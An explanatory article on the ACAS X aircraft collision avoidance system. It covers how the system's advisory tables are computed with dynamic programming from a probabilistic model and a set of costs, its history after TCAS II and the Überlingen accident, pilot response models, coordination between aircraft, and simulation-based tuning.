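# ACAS X: an aircraft collision avoidance policy computed in advance, and what has been proved about it

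## What is ACAS X, and why was it computed and not written by hand?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that aircraft carry to avoid colliding in flight. Each system tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely within the next minute, gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb" or "turn left". The designers supplied a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of penalties for undesirable outcomes. A computer then calculated the best instruction for every modelled situation in advance, and the results are stored in a numeric table on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded the work since 2009. The version for airliners is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), whose logic engineers wrote by hand.

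### What a collision avoidance system does

Most flights never need a collision avoidance system. Airways and altitude rules keep streams of traffic apart, and air traffic controllers separate individual aircraft. Collision avoidance is for when both have failed, so it works independently of the ground and alerts the crew directly. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review from Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, put the present rate for jet transports at roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours.

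*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS II detects nearby aircraft. Once a second, the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) sends a radio interrogation. Transponders on the other aircraft (the intruders) reply, usually with the aircraft's altitude. The signal's round-trip time gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

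If the system predicts a collision 20 to 48 seconds ahead, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the intruder and get ready. If the danger increases, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It is a spoken command such as "climb, climb", with the required vertical rate marked on an instrument. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS II gives only vertical resolution advisories because its bearing estimate is too coarse to show whether a left or right turn would help.

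When two aircraft both carry the system, their units exchange messages over a data link to choose opposite directions, so that they don't both climb. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its advisory and the other reverses. ACAS Xa, the airliner version, keeps TCAS's coordination scheme because aircraft with either system will share the same airspace for years.

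### The rules of TCAS II

The core of the TCAS II logic is simple enough to follow by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the software extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming in each case that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, up to 1,500 ft/min. It then chooses the direction that leaves more separation.

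The software then chooses the strength of the advisory. It tries several vertical rates in the chosen direction and picks the mildest that gives enough separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft/min and needs 400 ft of vertical separation. Slowing the descent to 500 ft/min is enough, so the software advises that. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, the advisory would be "climb".

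Real encounters are more complicated than this, so the full logic is long. Altitude reports come in rounded steps, position estimates lag behind sudden manoeuvres, and pilots respond differently. Engineers dealt with these problems by adding rules and thresholds. TCAS withholds an advisory when the intruder's track is too uncertain, issues none within 1,000 ft of the ground, and has many more rules for when to strengthen, weaken or reverse one. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond.

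That last condition matters because crews often do not respond as the logic assumes. Lincoln Laboratory recorded advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, and Kuchar and Drumm compared pilots' reactions to climb advisories with the 5-second, 1,500 ft/min assumption. Only 13% of responses met that assumption. In 63%, the pilot moved the right way but more slowly or more gently than assumed, and in 24% the pilot went the wrong way. Some of those pilots probably had the intruder in sight and saw no need to obey, which the logic could not take into account.

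### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev 154, both carrying TCAS, were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany after a series of failures in air traffic control. Forty-three seconds before impact, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS strengthened both advisories, but the aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first ones were issued, killing all 71 people on board.

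The software could have reversed the advisories, telling the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, which is roughly what would have saved them. The Tupolev was already descending, and the Boeing's crew had shown that they would comply. Kuchar and Drumm explained why no reversal came. Version 7, the version then in use, allowed a reversal only if four conditions held at once. The aircraft with the lower address had to trigger it, the current advisory had to look inadequate, the reversed one had to look adequate, and the two aircraft had to be at least 100 ft apart vertically. The Tupolev had the lower address, and its unit kept projecting the climb it had advised, even though the aircraft was descending. That climb would have cleared the Boeing, so the projection showed no problem until the final seconds. Giving the Boeing priority probably would not have helped either, because the two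 aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other's altitude throughout.

So the system's prediction assumed that the crew was complying, and the system never checked this against what the aircraft was doing. The crew's choice was one immediate cause of the accident, but the rule prevented the system from recovering from it. Researchers then searched European records and found ten cases, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, the system issued no reversal, and a collision or near miss followed. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years.

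### Six years for a small change

The repair came with TCAS Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists two major improvements. The advisory "level off, level off" replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", to which some pilots had responded by increasing their vertical rate instead of reducing it. The software can also now reverse an advisory when two aircraft keep converging within 100 ft of each other. The new reversal rule for two TCAS aircraft added its own thresholds, requiring that at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before closest approach.

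Developing and validating this short list took nearly six years, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). The work was difficult because the rules interact. A reversal that saves one pair of aircraft reduces the separation of another, and Katz and colleagues note that any change to the rules or their parameters can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Every change therefore needs extensive analysis before approval.

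TCAS was clearly going to need more edits. Holland and colleagues report that over 80% of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data occurred during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were passing each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 ft. Authorities also wanted to let aircraft fly closer together, which would make needless alerts even more frequent, and to introduce drones that cannot climb as TCAS requires. Holland and colleagues say the TCAS community considered its way of developing logic unsustainable. The FAA's TCAS office began formal research on ACAS X in 2009.

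Engineers choose the model and the penalties for outcomes such as alerts and collisions. Dynamic programming, a procedure that works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, then computes the table. The model gives a probability for each possible delay in the pilot's reaction, whereas TCAS assumes a delay of 5 seconds. To change the behaviour, engineers adjust the model or the penalties, recompute the table and upload it without changing the code. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that computers could not have supported this approach when TCAS was first developed. People must still decide how heavily to penalise a needless alert compared with a collision, and check the resulting table.

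### The members of the family

The versions differ in the aircraft they serve and the manoeuvres they can advise. The dates below come from EUROCONTROL's guide of April 2025.

| Version | Purpose | Advisories | First standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aircraft; successor to TCAS II | Vertical | 2018 |
| ACAS Xo | Optional addition to Xa for particular operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | Vertical | 2018 |
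| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft, with a wingspan under 50 ft | Vertical and horizontal | 2022 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Vertical and horizontal | In preparation, expected in 2025 |

### Some terms

The model behind the table is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and costs. In the vertical logic, a state consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the time left before they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The actions are the available advisories, including none. The largest cost is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. Issuing an alert, strengthening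 an advisory and reversing one have smaller costs. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the formula reproduces a set of examples. It consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, a unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Researchers have trained such networks to imitate the ACAS X tables because a network takes up much less memory than the tables.

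Three activities produce confidence in systems like these, and people often confuse them. Simulation testing means flying the system through a large number of artificial encounters, typically drawn from a statistical model of radar data, and counting the near mid-air collisions. The resulting rate is only as reliable as the encounter model. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. The proof covers only that property and range, and it depends on the assumptions that went into it. Certification is an official finding by an authority, such as the FAA or its European counterpart EASA, that equipment meets the applicable requirements, which include an industry standard. A system can be certified without being formally verified, or the reverse.

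### Three things called ACAS X

The literature uses the name ACAS X for three different things. One is the set of standardised tables, which belong to the industry standards for ACAS X equipment. A European Union regulation (2025) requires aircraft that voluntarily carry collision avoidance equipment to use "version 7.1 or ACAS Xa" as the logic, and EUROCONTROL dates the approval of ACAS Xa for European airspace to March 2025. Approving the logic is separate from installing equipment that uses it, and Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, reported that nobody had yet applied for a certificate for ACAS Xa equipment.

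The early ACAS Xu networks grew out of research on a prototype of the horizontal logic for drones. *Policy Compression* proposed training a deep neural network to approximate the prototype's large table. According to *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, by the software company MathWorks, 45 small networks totaling about 3 MB take the place of about 2 GB of tables. Researchers proved ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, and the networks became a standard test case for later tools.

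HCAS and VCAS are simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical, modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. Each has its own tables, which researchers compress into neural networks. In the public release of HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s, and 40 networks cover the whole system (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). The same paper reports that the state spaces in the full standards are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables.

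The ACAS X logic that Europe has approved is a table, and there is no sign that any authority has approved a neural network version. The best-known proofs concern networks that imitate a prototype of ACAS Xu, a different member of the family. Readers may think that regulators have certified a formally verified network because "ACAS Xu neural networks" appears in the titles of tutorials, and *ACAS X*, a project page from the computing centre MGHPCC, describes the whole family as using machine learning. Katz and colleagues, in a review that emphasises what regulators have accepted, mention neural compression only as something recent work has explored. As of April 2025, ACAS Xu had no approval for European airspace in any form. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still treated certification of a network version as a future goal, and EASA's latest draft guidance on artificial intelligence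 was open for consultation. Other researchers are trying to shrink the tables without neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses graphs of yes-or-no tests.

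## How does dynamic programming turn a model and a list of costs into advisories?

For every situation in the model, dynamic programming calculates the average cost of each available advisory, assuming the system chooses the lowest-cost advisory at every later step. The score table holds these averages. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the lowest average for its current situation.

Lincoln Laboratory developed the method in stages. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) set out the idea with a simple model in which an advisory could not change once issued. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) added reversals, stronger advisories, unpredictable pilots and noisy sensors. Most of the figures below come from Kochenderfer and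 Chryssanthacopoulos's prototype of the vertical logic, which predates the standardised ACAS Xa tables.

### States, advisories and costs

The prototype uses five variables to describe an encounter. Each can take only a limited number of values, because the table needs an entry for every combination.

| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
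| Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation | 0 to 40 s, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | See below | 23 |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.7 million states.

The fifth variable is needed because, in an MDP, the probabilities for the next state may depend only on the present state and action. A pilot who heard "climb" four seconds ago is about to act, while one who has just heard it is not, so the state has to include a countdown to the pilot's response. The two advisories that can open an encounter, climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min, have five countdown values each. Four follow-up advisories have three each, and "no advisory" has one, so the variable has 23 possible values.

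Follow-up advisories can reverse the first one, strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, or weaken it again afterwards. In the prototype's model, the pilot begins to follow a first advisory after 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g, and a follow-up after 3 seconds, accelerating at a third of g. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a later version that adds milder advisories such as "do not climb" and covers a wider range of altitudes and vertical rates, for a total of 15 million states.

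When no advisory is in effect, each aircraft receives a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The program replaces this distribution with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has probability 1/3. In the other four, which have probability 1/6 each, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or down by 3 ft/s². The resulting altitudes and rates usually fall between the values in the table, so the program divides the probability among the neighbouring entries. For example, if the new relative altitude is 130 ft, the entry for 100 ft gets 70% of the probability and the entry for 200 ft gets 30%.

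An NMAC costs 1. Issuing an alert costs 0.01, reversing an advisory another 0.01, and strengthening one 0.009. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001, so that the system ends an advisory once the danger has passed. Leaving aside any follow-up costs, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", and the later program tuned them at length.

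### The recursion

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, write the calculation as a single equation:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the minimum over every action a′ available there. The symbols mean the following:

- s is the present state, a is the action taken now, and k is the number of steps (here, seconds) left.
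- C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, such as 0.01 for a new alert.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- Jₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a now and the best available action at every later step.

When no time is left, the cost J₀ depends only on where the aircraft are. It is 1 if they are within 100 ft vertically and 0 otherwise. The program uses these known values to compute J₁ for every state and action, then uses J₁ to compute J₂, and so on back to the start of the encounter. The textbook example *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* points out that a single backward pass is enough because the time to a possible collision only decreases.

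Dynamic programming doesn't have to list every path an encounter could take, because each step needs only the results of the step after it. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, there are more possible paths than particles in the universe. In 2012 they reported that the problem could require up to 10 million states, that the optimisation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer, and that the table occupied about 300 MB uncompressed.

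Some papers minimise costs, as here, and others maximise rewards or scores. The two approaches differ only in sign. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that the quantity usually written Q in the reward version is −J. In a table of "scores", the best advisory may therefore have the highest or the lowest value, depending on the paper.

### A small example

This invented example is small enough to work by hand. The state is the ownship's altitude relative to the intruder, measured in blocks. If the ownship is at block 0 when time runs out, the aircraft collide, at a cost of 1. Each step with an alert costs 0.1.

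With no alert, the ownship stays in its block with probability 0.5 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.25 each. "Climb" moves it up by 0, 1 or 2 blocks with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. "Descend" moves it down by the same distances with the same probabilities.

One step before the end, at block 0, waiting leads to a collision half the time and so costs 0.5. Climbing costs 0.1 for the alert plus 0.2 for the 20% chance of staying at block 0, or 0.3 in total. At block 1, waiting costs 0.25 because the ownship may drift down, while climbing costs only the 0.1 for the alert. The lowest costs are therefore 0.3 at block 0, 0.1 at blocks 1 and −1, and 0 further away.

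These numbers are all the program needs for the step before. Two steps from the end, at block 0:

- Waiting costs 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20.
- Climbing costs 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22.

The full results for this step are below. The negative blocks mirror the positive ones.

| Block | Wait | Climb | Descend | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.220 | Wait |
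| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.320 | Climb |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.220 | Wait |

So the best policy is to alert when the ownship is slightly above the intruder but to wait when the two are at the same altitude, where the danger is greatest. Waiting there leads to a collision 10% of the time, against 4% for climbing at once. But an immediate climb often has to continue into the next step, so it uses 1.8 steps of alert on average, while waiting uses one. At a cost of 0.1 per step, saving 0.8 steps outweighs the extra 6 percentage points of collision risk.

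The result therefore depends on the cost of an alert. If an alert costs c, waiting at block 0 costs 0.10 + c and climbing costs 0.04 + 1.8c, so waiting is better only when c is above 0.075. When c is 0.01, waiting costs 0.11 and climbing costs 0.058, so it is better to climb at block 0. When c is above about 0.11, it is best to wait at block 1 as well.

### The notch

The prototype's table has the same feature. Plots of the best advisory for two level aircraft, with time on one axis and relative altitude on the other, show a region in which the system alerts. The early edge of this region has a notch where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because there the system waits to alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS does not delay in this way.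 The delay avoids some needless alerts and some advisories that the system would later have to reverse.

The prototype has a notch even though its alerts cost only 0.01, the value that removed the delay in the small example. One reason is that a real encounter has many more steps, and far from the possible collision, waiting another second adds very little risk. The small example behaves the same way if we extend it backwards with alerts at 0.01. Four steps before the end, waiting at block 0 has a cost of 0.0216 and climbing has a cost of 0.0251, so waiting is better again. The prototype also assigns a cost to reversals, which raises the cost of committing early to the wrong direction.

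Other designs alert as soon as the probability of a conflict passes a threshold. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, object that such methods leave out the effect of delaying a manoeuvre. The recursion includes this effect because the cost of waiting takes account of the best action a second later.

The plots also show that the policy reflects the model's simplifications. In the version with a fixed 5-second pilot delay, the system never issues its first alert in the last 5 seconds before a possible collision, because in that model the alert would add its cost without changing the outcome. A real pilot might react sooner, and when the model allows for this, the policy does include late alerts. The best advisory can even be to climb when the intruder is slightly above. If the ownship is already climbing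 at 1,500 ft/min and the possible collision is close, there is too little time to stop the climb and pass below.

### Separating vertical from horizontal motion

The five-variable model assumes that the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation is known. But either aircraft may turn, so nobody knows this time exactly. Modelling the horizontal motion directly would take three more variables: the range to the intruder, the relative speed, and the angle between the direction of relative motion and the line to the intruder. Each extra variable multiplies the size of the table. With the prototype's spacing, the vertical part has 213,000 states, not counting time, and the horizontal part has 730,000. Combining them would give about 155 billion states.

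Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid this by solving the vertical and horizontal parts separately. The system's advisories tell the pilot to climb or descend, so it can influence only the vertical part. The horizontal part therefore has to be forecast but not optimised.

For the vertical part, the program runs the recursion as before and stores the cost of each advisory for every remaining time until horizontal conflict from 0 to 39 seconds, and for the case in which the aircraft stay horizontally apart for longer. For the horizontal part, a second backward calculation gives the probability of each of these times. The aircraft are in horizontal conflict now if they are within 500 ft of each other. The probability that conflict begins in exactly one second is the probability of moving into that zone at the next step. The probability for two seconds is calculated from the one for one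 second, and so on.

In flight, the system combines the two tables by multiplying the cost of an advisory at each possible time to conflict by the probability of that time, then adding up the results. If a conflict is equally likely to come in 10 seconds or not at all, the cost of "climb" is the average of its costs in those two cases. The two tables together take about 500 MB, while a single table would take over 1 TB.

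In one simulated encounter, the horizontal table gave a 40% probability that no conflict would occur within 40 seconds, and an average time to conflict of 12 seconds if one did. The system advised the pilot to descend because "descend" had the lowest cost, at 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for "climb". Dividing range by closing speed, much as TCAS does, would have given a single estimate of 21.65 seconds. Over a million simulated encounters, a version that used single estimates of this kind alerted 939,745 times, while the version that used the full set of probabilities alerted 540,113 times. Both prevented nearly every NMAC, with one remaining for the single-estimate version and two for the other.

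The separation depends on three assumptions:

- Advisories do not affect horizontal motion.
- Until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, costs depend only on the vertical state and the advisory.
- The encounter ends when they come that close.

The last assumption fails when two aircraft fly nearly parallel, since they can stay within 500 ft of each other for many seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore added five more steps at time zero so that the system can still alert then. The first assumption rules out advisories to turn, which is why the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu needs a separate table with seven variables.

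### Modelling the pilot

The recordings around Boston showed that few pilots respond after exactly 5 seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer therefore replaced the countdown with a probability. In each second after an opening advisory, the pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. For follow-up advisories, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is 3 seconds.

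Two versions of the pilot response model differ in what happens when the advisory changes. In the simpler one, with 13 response states, a pilot who does not react to the new advisory also stops following the old one. In the other, with 49 states, the pilot may keep following the old one. The 49-state version leads to a policy that reverses advisories earlier and in a larger region of the table, because a pilot told to reverse a descent may keep descending for a while.

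To test the effect, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters, drawn from a model based on nine months of radar data. They compared tables optimised for different pilots:

| Pilot assumed in the optimisation | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, pilots with fixed delays | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, pilots with random delays (13-state model) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 |
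| Random delay (13-state model) | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The table optimised for fixed delays did well only when the simulated pilots behaved as assumed. A table that allowed for random delays performed almost as well when delays were fixed, and it roughly halved the risk when delays varied.

Neither model includes pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises, as some of the Boston pilots and the Tupolev's crew did. Both also leave out variation in how strongly pilots respond. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested fitting a better model to radar recordings of aircraft with TCAS.

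### Choosing an advisory in flight

The table is computed as if the state were known exactly, but the sensors give only an estimate. In the simulations with noisy sensors, the standard error is 50 ft for range and 10 degrees for bearing, and the intruder's altitude is reported in steps of 25 ft. Once a second, a tracking program combines the new measurements with a prediction from the previous second to produce a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability.

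These samples also include how the pilot is responding. After a "descend" advisory, the system compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the rates expected from a pilot who is complying and from one who is not, and updates the probability of each using Bayes' rule. In one simulated encounter, ten seconds after the pilot began to follow a strengthened advisory, the system put the probability of compliance at 0.95. TCAS Version 7, the version in use at Überlingen, made no such estimate. The update covers only the behaviours in the pilot model, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that it may become unstable if a pilot does something the model does not account for.

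For each advisory, the system then looks up the cost at every sample, multiplies it by the sample's weight, and adds up the results. If a sample falls between table entries, the system uses an average of the neighbouring costs. It chooses the advisory with the lowest total.

Weighting costs by probability can lead to a different choice than acting on the most likely state. In the small example, suppose that, two steps before the end, the ownship is at block 1 with probability 0.6 and at block −1 with probability 0.4. A system that acted only on the more likely position would climb. The weighted cost of climbing is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.20, while waiting costs 0.125 at either block. So the system waits, even though it would alert at either block if the ownship's position were certain.

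The table stores a cost for every advisory, not just the name of the best one, because the system chooses an advisory in flight by averaging costs across samples and neighbouring entries. Storing only the best advisory would take less memory, but the system couldn't average "climb" and "descend".

The weighted total is an approximation because it accounts for present uncertainty but treats the state as fully known from the next second onwards. The system therefore never chooses an action to gain information, and it overestimates how much information will be available after waiting. The method is known to do badly in problems where some actions reveal much more than others. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to matter little for collision avoidance, because the choice of advisory hardly affects how well the sensors can locate the intruder.

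The exact alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy depends on the probabilities of all possible states rather than on a single state. Solving one exactly is usually infeasible. Bai, Hsu and colleagues worked directly with such models for drones in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, using a sampling algorithm instead of a grid of states.

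Some requirements do not fit into the table because they depend on facts outside the state, such as height above the ground or how long ago an advisory ended. Asmar and Kochenderfer handle these with online costs, which the system adds to the table's costs during flight. An infinite cost blocks all advisories near the ground. The block ends when the aircraft climbs through 1,100 ft and returns when it descends through 900 ft, which keeps the block from switching on and off around a single limit. Restarting an advisory within 10 seconds of ending it adds a cost of 0.05, twenty times the cost of an ordinary alert in that version.

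These additions bring back some of the hand-written rules and thresholds that the optimisation was meant to replace. They also weaken the claim that the policy is optimal, because the recursion assumes that the system can take the lowest-cost action at every later step, and an online cost may block that action.

### Several intruders

Modelling a second intruder inside the table would add at least three variables, which is out of the question. Asmar and Kochenderfer instead look up the costs for each intruder as if it were alone and then combine them. They compared two ways of doing this, with the following invented costs:

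| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Second intruder | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours "climb", which is ideal against the second intruder but risky against the first. Taking the larger cost for each advisory favours "descend", whose worst case is the mildest. Adding can also delay the alert, because it counts the cost of alerting once per intruder although the pilot hears only one alert.

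With either method, a distant and harmless aircraft could influence the choice. The system therefore considers an intruder only if that intruder alone would trigger an alert. After this change, the two methods gave very similar policies. When one intruder is above and another below, the system can also tell the pilot to level off and pass between them, an option missing from the single-intruder table.

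The main weakness is that the system cannot alert earlier for two intruders than for one, although passing above or below both may take more time. In simulated encounters between three aircraft, ACAS X had a lower overall risk than TCAS in every combination of equipment that Asmar and Kochenderfer tested. But when two aircraft carried ACAS X and the third had no collision avoidance system, ACAS X caused about 31 NMACs per 100,000 encounters that would not have happened without any system, compared with 22 for TCAS. Many occurred when a manoeuvre to avoid the other equipped aircraft took the ownship towards the third.

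### Coordination between equipped aircraft

The table treats every intruder as an aircraft without a collision avoidance system. If the intruder has one, the two systems coordinate entirely through online costs. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other a "do not climb" message, and the receiving system assigns an infinite cost to every upward advisory. As in TCAS, the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority in a tie.

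Lincoln Laboratory had also tried optimising the actions of both aircraft together. The benefit was small, and simpler schemes did better. More realistic models, in which each aircraft has its own uncertain view of the encounter, are too hard to solve.

Asmar and Kochenderfer found that two additions made the simple scheme much safer. The first makes the aircraft with priority respect the other aircraft's choice if that aircraft alerted first. In one simulated encounter without this rule, the two aircraft reversed their advisories several times and passed 15 ft apart vertically. With it, they passed 340 ft apart.

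The second addition stops the aircraft with priority from reversing for 10 seconds after a conflicting message if the intruder is within 200 ft vertically. It is needed because the table's model does not include an intruder that manoeuvres to cooperate, so the system may not recognise the other aircraft's manoeuvre in time and may reverse into its path.

The risk ratio measures the effect as the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. These results come from half a million simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft, each run twice with the priority swapped.

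| Scheme | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 0.049 |
| Blocking incompatible advisories | 0.011 |
| Also respecting the first advisory | 0.0059 |
| All online costs, including the limit on reversals | 0.0033 |
| TCAS with its own coordination | 0.0088 |

A limit on reversals is worrying after Überlingen, so Asmar and Kochenderfer repeated the simulations with one pilot ignoring every advisory. When that pilot was in the aircraft without priority, the limit raised the risk ratio from 0.025 to 0.029, compared with 0.051 for TCAS. When that pilot was in the aircraft with priority, the limit made little difference, and the risk ratio was 0.038 for ACAS X and 0.074 for TCAS. The limit therefore makes ACAS X slightly worse when the pilot without priority ignores advisories, and much better when both pilots comply.

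Coordinating turns is harder than coordinating vertical maneuvers, where the two systems only need to choose opposite directions. With turns, the geometry determines whether it is better for the aircraft to go the same way or opposite ways. The project page *uav coordination* describes a solution for drones that also uses dynamic programming to compute a table in advance. Aircraft with different collision avoidance systems can share this table to choose compatible turns.

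## Who decided what the optimiser should aim for, and how well did the result perform?

Engineers and aviation experts from Lincoln Laboratory and several partner organisations set the costs that the recursion minimises. They repeatedly tested the resulting table in simulation and changed the costs when they disliked how it behaved. Holland and colleagues describe nine of these iterations, which took fifteen months and produced the logic for a flight test in August 2013.

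### One tuning cycle

Each cycle began by computing a table from the current costs. The team then ran the table and TCAS through identical encounters, with the same sensor noise and the same model of the pilot, and compared three kinds of measure:

- Safety, mainly the risk ratio.
- Operational suitability, which covers how often the system alerts during normal flying and how far its advisories depart from what the aircraft is already doing.
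- Pilot acceptability, which covers surprising advisories. These include reversals and "crossing" advisories, which tell a pilot to pass through the intruder's altitude. Pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when that is the safest course.

ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, so the hand-written system set the standard for its replacement.

After each comparison, the reviewers listed the measures on which the table fell short, described the behaviour they wanted and ranked their requests. The tuning team identified the costs that influenced that behaviour and adjusted them by hand or with an automated search. If no existing cost addressed a request, the team could add a new one. They then recomputed the table and repeated the process.

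The experts also examined hundreds of individual encounters, especially those in which ACAS X and TCAS behaved very differently. When they found undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms so that a program could count how often it happened across the whole collection of encounters. They used a cockpit simulator to judge whether alerts came at a workable time and lasted for a sensible period.

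The experts had to use considerable judgement, for example in deciding when a reversal was acceptable. In these simulations the pilot of the ownship always responded as expected, so the experts accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred dangerously after the first alert. Otherwise, they reasoned, the system should have chosen a better first advisory.

### Where the encounters came from

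Near mid-air collisions are so rare that even a large set of radar recordings contains too few to measure collision risk. So Lincoln Laboratory built an encounter model from nine months of US radar data and used it to generate millions of artificial encounters. Such models are Bayesian networks, or linked tables of probabilities. One table might give the likelihood of each climb rate for aircraft in a given altitude band (Stroeve, 2023, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*). Drawing a value from each table in turn produces a new pair of flight paths that resembles real traffic.

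Europe later built its own version, which EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes. It draws on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. Where TCAS had issued an advisory in a recording, the analysts removed its effect, because a simulation has to start from the path the aircraft would otherwise have flown. For the safety tests, they used 9 million generated encounters and made every pair of aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally. TCAS and ACAS Xa give only vertical advisories, so whether such a pair has an NMAC depends on the vertical separation.

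Kochenderfer and colleagues list three other sources of test encounters for the US programme:

- **Recorded alerts.** These are radar tracks from more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS alerted. They show how a new system would affect everyday traffic.
- **Models of particular procedures**, such as approaches to parallel runways. Analysts can add pilot or controller errors that would take decades to observe often enough.
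- **Stress tests.** Analysts took flight paths recorded before TCAS existed and altered them to go beyond anything in the data. Such tests are meant to expose the limits of the logic, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains in its evaluation of a proposed change to TCAS.

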